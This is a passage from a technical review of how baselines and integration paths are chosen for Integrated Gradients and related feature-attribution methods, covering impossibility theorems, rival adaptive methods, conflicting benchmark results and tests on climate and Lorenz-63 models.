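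Completeness can also fail for paths that follow the gradient. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that even IG is undefined for f = max(x₁, x₂) on the line from (0,0) to (1,1), because the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on it. A straight line rarely runs along such a kink, but a search can be drawn to one. This happened on IG²'s zigzag path, where the attributions didn't add up to the correct total.

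### Can attributions predict what the model will do?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for methods such as IG and Shapley values, a positive attribution for income doesn't in general imply that more income would help, though people often read it that way.

A user wants to know how the output responds when feature j moves by up to δ from its current value. The user must use only the attributions to decide between two possible behaviors, such as rising and falling. Let p be the user's lowest chance of being right over all models with the first behavior, and q the lowest chance over all models with the second. The theorem is that p + q ≤ 1 for any complete and linear method. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat it.

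The theorem assumes that the baseline value of feature j lies outside the range the user is asking about, and that the set of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions, as the set of ReLU networks does.

The proof builds two models that behave differently near the input and then adjusts them farther away until their attributions match. Suppose an applicant has an income of 3 and the baseline is 0:

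| Income | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Score from model B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Income is the only feature that affects the score in either model, so the completeness and dummy axioms give it an attribution of 2 in both. A higher income would raise the applicant's score in model A and lower it in model B.

Such failures can occur without carefully matched pairs. Bilodeau and colleagues also study the models f(x) = a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They prove that, for a range of baselines, the attribution and the gradient have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of these models.

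They then ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions could predict the direction of the effect, or whether the effect would be unusually large. IG and Shapley values were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient and two other local methods did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images they too were close to guessing.

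Part of IG's poor result on direction comes from the experiment's test, which checks only whether the attribution exceeds a threshold. One of the two baselines was each feature's average. With that baseline, IG gives a negative attribution to a below-average income even in a linear model where more income always helps, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is negative. Dividing the attribution by xᵢ − x′ᵢ would recover the right sign. The other baseline was each feature's minimum, so this difference was almost never negative, which may be why IG generally did better with it. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every way of interpreting the attributions.

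### Does the theorem reach adaptive methods?

Guided IG isn't exempt, even though it isn't linear, because Bilodeau and colleagues use a much weaker form of linearity that concerns only models that add up separate functions of single features. In such a model, the partial derivative for a feature depends only on that feature's value, so every path between the same endpoints gives feature j the same attribution, fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ). The failure in the pay example arose from the product x₁ · x₂, which isn't a model of this kind.

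The proof therefore applies to Guided IG with any baseline chosen without using the model. It also applies to Blur IG for any pixel whose blurred value lies outside the range. Changing the path doesn't avoid the result, because models A and B depend on a single feature, and every path from a given baseline gives that feature the same attribution.

It doesn't directly cover Boundary IG, because it fixes the baseline before constructing the models, but an even simpler example does. Let the margins be f(z) = z − 1 and g(z) = 5 − z, and let the input be z = 3. Both margins are 2 at the input and 0 at their boundary, so Boundary IG returns 2 for both, although f increases with z and g decreases. IG with a fixed baseline would distinguish these two linear models.

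Showing the user the baseline as well as the attribution solves this case, because the boundary is at 1 for f and at 5 for g, but it doesn't solve every case. One margin might fall steadily from 2 at z = 3 to 0 at z = 5, while another rises to 3 at z = 4 and then drops to 0 at z = 5. If neither has a closer boundary on the other side of z = 3, both have the same baseline and the same attribution, but a small increase in z has opposite effects on the two margins. The baseline does reliably show that an increase of 2 would bring the prediction to the decision boundary, but a user can learn that from the baseline search without computing any attributions.

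### What follows for the choice of baseline

The theorem applies equally to black, gray, blurred and average baselines, as long as they lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them. Moving the baseline toward the input helps with questions about small changes. For a smooth model, the attribution divided by xᵢ − x′ᵢ then approaches the gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove is reliable for sufficiently small changes. But this gives up the comparison with a distant baseline that IG was designed to make.

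That comparison can still be worth making. In the pay example, IG's answer of (1,1) describes how pay rose from 0 to 2 along a particular path, not what another hour would earn. Someone who wants that forecast can change the hours and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and calculate how many runs it could take. For example, a user might want to know whether changing any of ten features by 5% can shift the output by more than 1%. Provided that the output can't change too steeply, they need roughly 20,000 runs to detect such an effect over 90% of the time with no false alarms.

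## Do these methods remove arbitrary choices or add new ones?

Every proposal so far leaves some settings for a person to choose. Supporters of optimized baselines can argue that these settings are easier to defend than a black image. Critics can answer that this only replaces a guess about the baseline with a guess about the settings. Others deny that the baseline was ever a guess, because users choose it to specify the question they are asking.

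### The case for replacing a guess with a rule

The main argument for automating the choice is that people have no good way to make it. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post about using IG on the hidden layers of neural networks, supports the straight-line path with an extra axiom. Under this axiom, if we rotate the axes until a layer's activations lie along one of them, that coordinate should get all the credit. The axiom doesn't determine the baseline, and Apollo Research reports having no principled way to pick one. Average activations conflict from one layer to the next, even though they look like a natural choice. For example, if a layer squares an input that is −1 or 1 equally often, the average input is 0, which the layer turns into 0, but the average output is 1.

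Many users never choose a baseline. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Carefully choose the baseline* that some popular attribution methods are built to compare the input with all zeros, often without the user's knowledge. If the user first shifts each feature to have an average of zero, all zeros now represents the average input, so a routine step of data preparation determines the baseline.

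An explicit rule is better than leaving the choice of baseline to the analyst. Anyone can read, criticize and rerun the rule, and it applies the same way to every input, so an analyst has less room to try several baselines and keep the attribution map that looks best. The rule can have settings, as long as they matter less than the choice they replace. This seems true of the method that searches for a baseline with the same logits as the input. Nearly all of its gain came from the baseline, and the search settings reportedly made little difference.

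### The case that the guess has only moved

In the three-norm example, x₁ received 75%, 90% or 100% of the credit, depending on which norm was used to find the nearest boundary point. A doctor can see that a black image is a strange thing to compare a scan with, but few could say whether the L2 norm suits a table of blood tests. On this view, optimization makes things worse because it replaces one visible guess with several that only a specialist would notice.

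The table lists what each family of methods removes and adds, and whether its own principle settles the additions.

| Family | Choice removed | Choices added | Does the principle fix them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral output (maximum entropy, neutrality baseline) | Baseline values | Neutral level, logits or probabilities, search or quantile rule, dataset | No; many inputs share any given output |
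| Nearest boundary point (Boundary IG) | Baseline values | Norm, units, score to explain, attacks, fallback | No; it usually fixes the point once someone has set the norm and units |
| Adversarial routes (AGI, MFABA, IG²) | Baseline and path | Rival classes or references, step rule, step size, stopping rule | No |
| Realistic counterfactuals | Baseline values | Class to compare with, generator, its training data, loss weights | The question can fix the class, but not the rest |
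| Blur IG | Color of the baseline | Maximum blur, treatment of edges | Mostly for the blur, no for the edges |
| Guided IG | Shape of the path | Number of anchors | No |
| Optimal paths (SAMP, Geodesic IG, Manifold IG, Spectral IG) | Straight line | Objective, penalty weights, second model or overlap | Rarely; some objectives also leave ties |
| Training on a score (BEE) | Choice among listed baselines | Score, its replacement value, the list, number of draws | No; the score ranks maps but can't justify itself |
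| Fewest patterns (Ren and colleagues) | Baseline values | Type of pattern, which patterns to penalize | Largely, for someone who accepts the type of pattern |

The last column distinguishes these methods better than a count of their settings would. Blur IG's maximum blur mostly affects accuracy, while the choice of norm or the number of anchors changes what the attribution means. The critics' case is weaker where a setting has little effect, because many harmless settings could still be better than one choice that determines the whole map.

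### The case for declaring the baseline

Mamalakis and colleagues trained a small network on simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100. From one year's map of surface temperatures, it estimates the global average temperature that remains after random variation averages out. For a map of 2022, the network predicted 15.4°C. They then explained this one prediction with IG from four baselines:

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Total to explain | Regions with the most attribution |
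|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | 15.4°C | Most of the globe between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

Using the zero baseline explains why the planet isn't at freezing point, and using the second explains why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century. A climate scientist could want either answer, so optimization couldn't find the "right" baseline unless the scientist first chose which question to ask. Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, gave almost identical maps whenever it used the same baseline. For this network, the choice of baseline mattered far more than the choice between the two methods.

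Sarpong and Commey generalize this view, arguing that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They regard baseline dependence as correct behavior that becomes a failure only if researchers don't state their baseline or present the result as the one true attribution. Their ten-item checklist includes reporting the output explained, the baseline, the path, the number of steps and the method's known weaknesses. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, likewise recommend using the scientific question to define the baseline and publishing the baseline with every attribution.

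The same reasoning applies to the path. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) compares the straight line with Shapley values, which average over every path that changes one feature at a time. Ward and colleagues trained a classifier on 600 points clustered along a diagonal and explained its predictions for some of those points. Both methods gave the two features about equal credit. They then retrained the classifier with extra points scattered across the whole area, which mainly changed its behavior away from the diagonal. With 200 extra points, Shapley values made the first feature up to six times as important as the second, while the straight-line result changed little.

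Shapley paths leave the diagonal and cross the regions where the classifier had changed, whereas the straight lines mostly stay where data are plentiful. Ward and colleagues conclude that neither answer is wrong. Shapley values suit features that change all at once, such as whether a player is on a team, because a player can't partly join. The straight line suits gradual changes, and Ward and colleagues recommend it when there is no clearly better choice because it usually stays closer to the data.

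Some optimized baselines fit this position well. "What is the smallest change that would get this applicant rejected?" is a clear question, and users can answer it with Boundary IG's baseline once they specify how to measure a change. "What does the image contain that an uninformative image doesn't?" is much less clear, because the uninformative image isn't defined.

Stating the question a baseline should answer settles only part of the choice, because the question can be vague. A huge number of images give every class the same probability, so a choice remains even if, as Mamalakis and colleagues argue, a classifier needs only one uninformative baseline because its classes already supply the comparison. The choice of rival class also matters. AGI's explanation of "koala" included the tree trunk for some rival classes and left it out for others. Even a good question, such as how a scan differs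 from a healthy one, leaves thousands of pixel values unspecified.

Declaring a choice also doesn't justify it. One of Sarpong and Commey's completed example checklists lists a baseline with a blur width of 30 pixels but gives no reason for 30. A declaration can be wrong, too. Their table of axioms, which researchers are supposed to consult when filling in the checklist, lists Guided IG as satisfying linearity and violating symmetry. But the pay example in the previous section showed that Guided IG violates linearity, and its inventors proved that it satisfies symmetry.

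### What did other teams find?

If optimized paths were a clear improvement, teams with no stake in them should find that they score higher. Barkan and colleagues compared their own method, BEE, with IG, Guided IG and Blur IG, each run with its inventors' recommended settings. Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, tested the same three methods on ten networks, using 33,000 to 39,000 correctly classified ImageNet images per network. The table shows both teams' results for ResNet101, in percent. The softmax information curve is the recovery test from earlier sections. The accuracy information curve records whether the predicted class is correct rather than how probable it is.

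| Test | Team | IG | Guided IG | Blur IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Barkan and colleagues | 39.87 | 37.92 | 36.04 |
| Insertion | Singhi and Kumari | 18.4 | 21.3 | 43.0 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | Barkan and colleagues | 13.49 | 14.18 | 13.95 |
| Softmax information curve | Barkan and colleagues | 54.67 | 55.04 | 56.98 |
| Softmax information curve | Singhi and Kumari | 2.5 | 1.5 | 58.8 |
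| Accuracy information curve | Barkan and colleagues | 51.92 | 53.38 | 53.36 |
| Accuracy information curve | Singhi and Kumari | 17.4 | 15.4 | 69.3 |

The two teams disagree about Guided IG on every test they share. Barkan and colleagues found it worse than IG on insertion and slightly better on both information curves, while Singhi and Kumari found it better on insertion and worse on both curves. Across the ten networks, Guided IG beat IG on insertion in eight but had a lower accuracy information curve in all ten. Both methods started from the same black image there, so the baseline can't explain the difference between their scores.

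Blur IG's results are even less stable. In Singhi and Kumari's tests, its insertion score was 0.430 on ResNet101 but 0.140 on the similar ResNet152, and 0.256 on VGG19 but 0.039 on VGG16. Plain IG's score hardly differed within either pair. Differences this large between similar networks could come from the software as easily as from the method. Singhi and Kumari had to write much of the evaluation code themselves because the published code was incomplete.

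On four further scores, Barkan and colleagues found IG ahead on two, Guided IG on one and Blur IG on one. Plain IG therefore led on four of eight scores, although these four overlap so much that they amount to about two separate tests. The evidence shows that the advantage of adaptive paths depends on the score, the network and the details of the test, not that these paths are worse than straight lines. This dependence is hard to reconcile with the idea that adaptive paths have removed an arbitrary choice.

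### Why can't scores settle the matter?

The methods in these comparisons tend to do well on tests that share their starting point. IG usually starts from black, and Barkan and colleagues' insertion and deletion tests fill in missing pixels with black by default. Blur IG starts from a blurred image, as the information curves do, and it beat IG on both curves in each team's results. In Singhi and Kumari's tests, Blur IG's accuracy information curve was higher than IG's on nine of ten networks. Barkan and colleagues found the same trends when they filled in pixels with other values, which is some evidence against the shared starting point as the explanation, but their default setting still builds a baseline into the test.

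A related score, infidelity, has the same problem in a more general form. It is the squared difference between the summed attributions of the removed features and the actual fall in output, averaged over many removals. Sarpong and Commey cite a result that, for any set of removals, a formula gives the attribution with the lowest error. The choice of removals therefore determines which attribution scores best.

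In the pay example, either of two opposite attributions can get a perfect score, depending on the test. Two hours at a rate of 1 earn 2, and removing a feature sets it to zero. If the test removes either the hours alone or both features, pay falls by 2 each time, and the attribution (2,0) predicts both results perfectly. If the test removes either the rate alone or both features, (0,2) predicts both results perfectly. The two most extreme baselines in the first section gave these same attributions.

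Researchers rarely report these choices. The model checklist with the unexplained blur width also lists an insertion score of 0.74, but not the image the insertion test started from. The checklist has no item for it, although Sarpong and Commey themselves warn that insertion and deletion scores depend strongly on the baseline.

A method can also score highly yet fail on a simple case. Singhi and Kumari mainly studied IDGI, a technique by Yang and colleagues that changes how IG divides the credit. At each step of the path, IDGI splits the change in output among the features in proportion to their squared gradients. It improved IG on all ten networks, raising its insertion score on DenseNet121 from 0.127 to 0.374. But IDGI fails when a lender's score is income minus debt, with an income of 2, a debt of 1 and a baseline of zeros. The lender's score rises by 1 and the two squared gradients are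 equal, so IDGI gives income and debt 0.5 each. IG gives income 2 and debt −1, which correctly shows that the debt lowered the score.

Bounding boxes need no replacement value, but they record where people see the object, which may not be what the network relies on.

### What do models with known answers show?

A model whose inner workings are known would seem to avoid all this. Higgs and colleagues used the Lorenz-63 system, three equations for simplified convection that meteorologists use to study chaos. They trained a network to predict the system's state a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly. They then used the exact derivatives of the known equations to build three reference explanations: the plain derivative, the derivative multiplied by the input, and the derivative averaged along a straight line from the mean state, as in IG.

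Each family of methods matched the reference built from its own formula. Attribution sizes correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, apart from one method that handles negative evidence differently, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched reference. We therefore can't use the known equations to determine which formula is right. We can use them to check whether the network has learned the correct derivatives, once someone has chosen the formula and the baseline. Higgs and colleagues didn't test any optimized baselines or adaptive paths.

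The explanations differed most from the references where the network forecast best. In stable regions, small errors don't grow, so a network can forecast well there even if its derivatives are wrong. An explanation that conflicts with known physics may therefore faithfully describe a network that learned the physics badly.

Higgs and colleagues also describe an earlier benchmark that uses a sum of separate functions, one for each input, so that the true contributions are known. It can test many methods, but it can't help researchers choose a path, because every path gives the same attributions for such a sum. The contributions still depend on the baseline.

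Tests with planted shortcuts are more useful here because they can distinguish between baselines. For text classifiers, Sarpong and Commey recommend adding a telltale word to the training data, confirming that the trained model relies on it, and checking whether an attribution method ranks it near the top. The healthy baseline from the clinic-label example would fail such a test, which matters to someone looking for shortcuts but not to a doctor who wants to see the tumor.

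### What would make a choice less arbitrary?

A choice matters less if other defensible choices lead to the same conclusion. In the climate example, the baselines from the nineteenth century and from the end of the twenty-first both assigned high attribution to the Himalayas, eastern Asia and the Southern Ocean, and little to the polar regions, even though the polar regions warm strongly. A researcher can report this pattern with some confidence. The deep tropics appear important only with the zero baseline, so that result applies only to that comparison.

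Ward and colleagues identify a class of models for which IG's straight-line path and Shapley values give the same attributions from any baseline. These models are sums of single-feature functions and products of two features. In the pay example, with baseline (0,0), changing one feature at a time gives attributions of (0,2) or (2,0), depending on which feature changes first. The average of the two is (1,1), the same as IG's attribution.

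This also means that comparing two attribution maps can show something about the model that neither map shows by itself. If two paths between the same endpoints give different attributions, the model must contain interactions between features, because otherwise every path would give the same attributions. If the straight line and Shapley values differ, these interactions must go beyond simple products of two features. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods use different baselines or paths, their disagreement reflects those choices and not the model, but when the endpoints are the same, the disagreement also depends on the model.

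A method's maps should at least agree across settings that shouldn't matter. Singhi and Kumari noticed that Guided IG produced starkly different maps on a GPU and a CPU. Its path depends on which partial derivatives are smallest, so tiny rounding differences may change the order in which pixels move. When they compared maps for images before and after JPEG compression, Guided IG's maps changed the most of the three methods. Guided IG tends to keep its attributions small, so their size probably doesn't explain the larger change.

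However, agreement between settings is weak evidence when they share a flaw. With a black baseline, IG and Guided IG (with any number of anchors) both give black pixels zero attribution. A useful comparison must include a setting without that flaw, such as a white baseline.

Fixing the settings in advance prevents researchers from choosing whichever number of anchors gives the best score, though it doesn't make 20 anchors more correct than 10. The two independent comparisons come closest to this, since both used recommended or default settings on networks that the methods' inventors hadn't necessarily tuned for. Guided IG's advantage became inconsistent under those conditions. *FRInGe* instead tuned its settings for each network, so its results show what the method can achieve with tuning rather than what a new user should expect.

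A defined task gives the clearest reason to prefer one baseline, because it replaces the question of which baseline is best with one that has a measurable answer. Albini and colleagues, for example, measured how much rejected loan applicants would have to change to get approved. Higgs and colleagues describe a similar case from air-quality forecasting, where researchers used an attribution method to find a small set of inputs that received about 80% of the credit. A network retrained on only these inputs forecast about as well as the original. If the goal is a cheaper forecasting system, this is a success however the baseline was chosen.

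The success is limited to the task. Higgs and colleagues warn that when inputs are correlated, a network can do well using a subset of them that has little to do with the real mechanism. The same baseline might do badly at finding a faulty sensor, so that use would need its own test.
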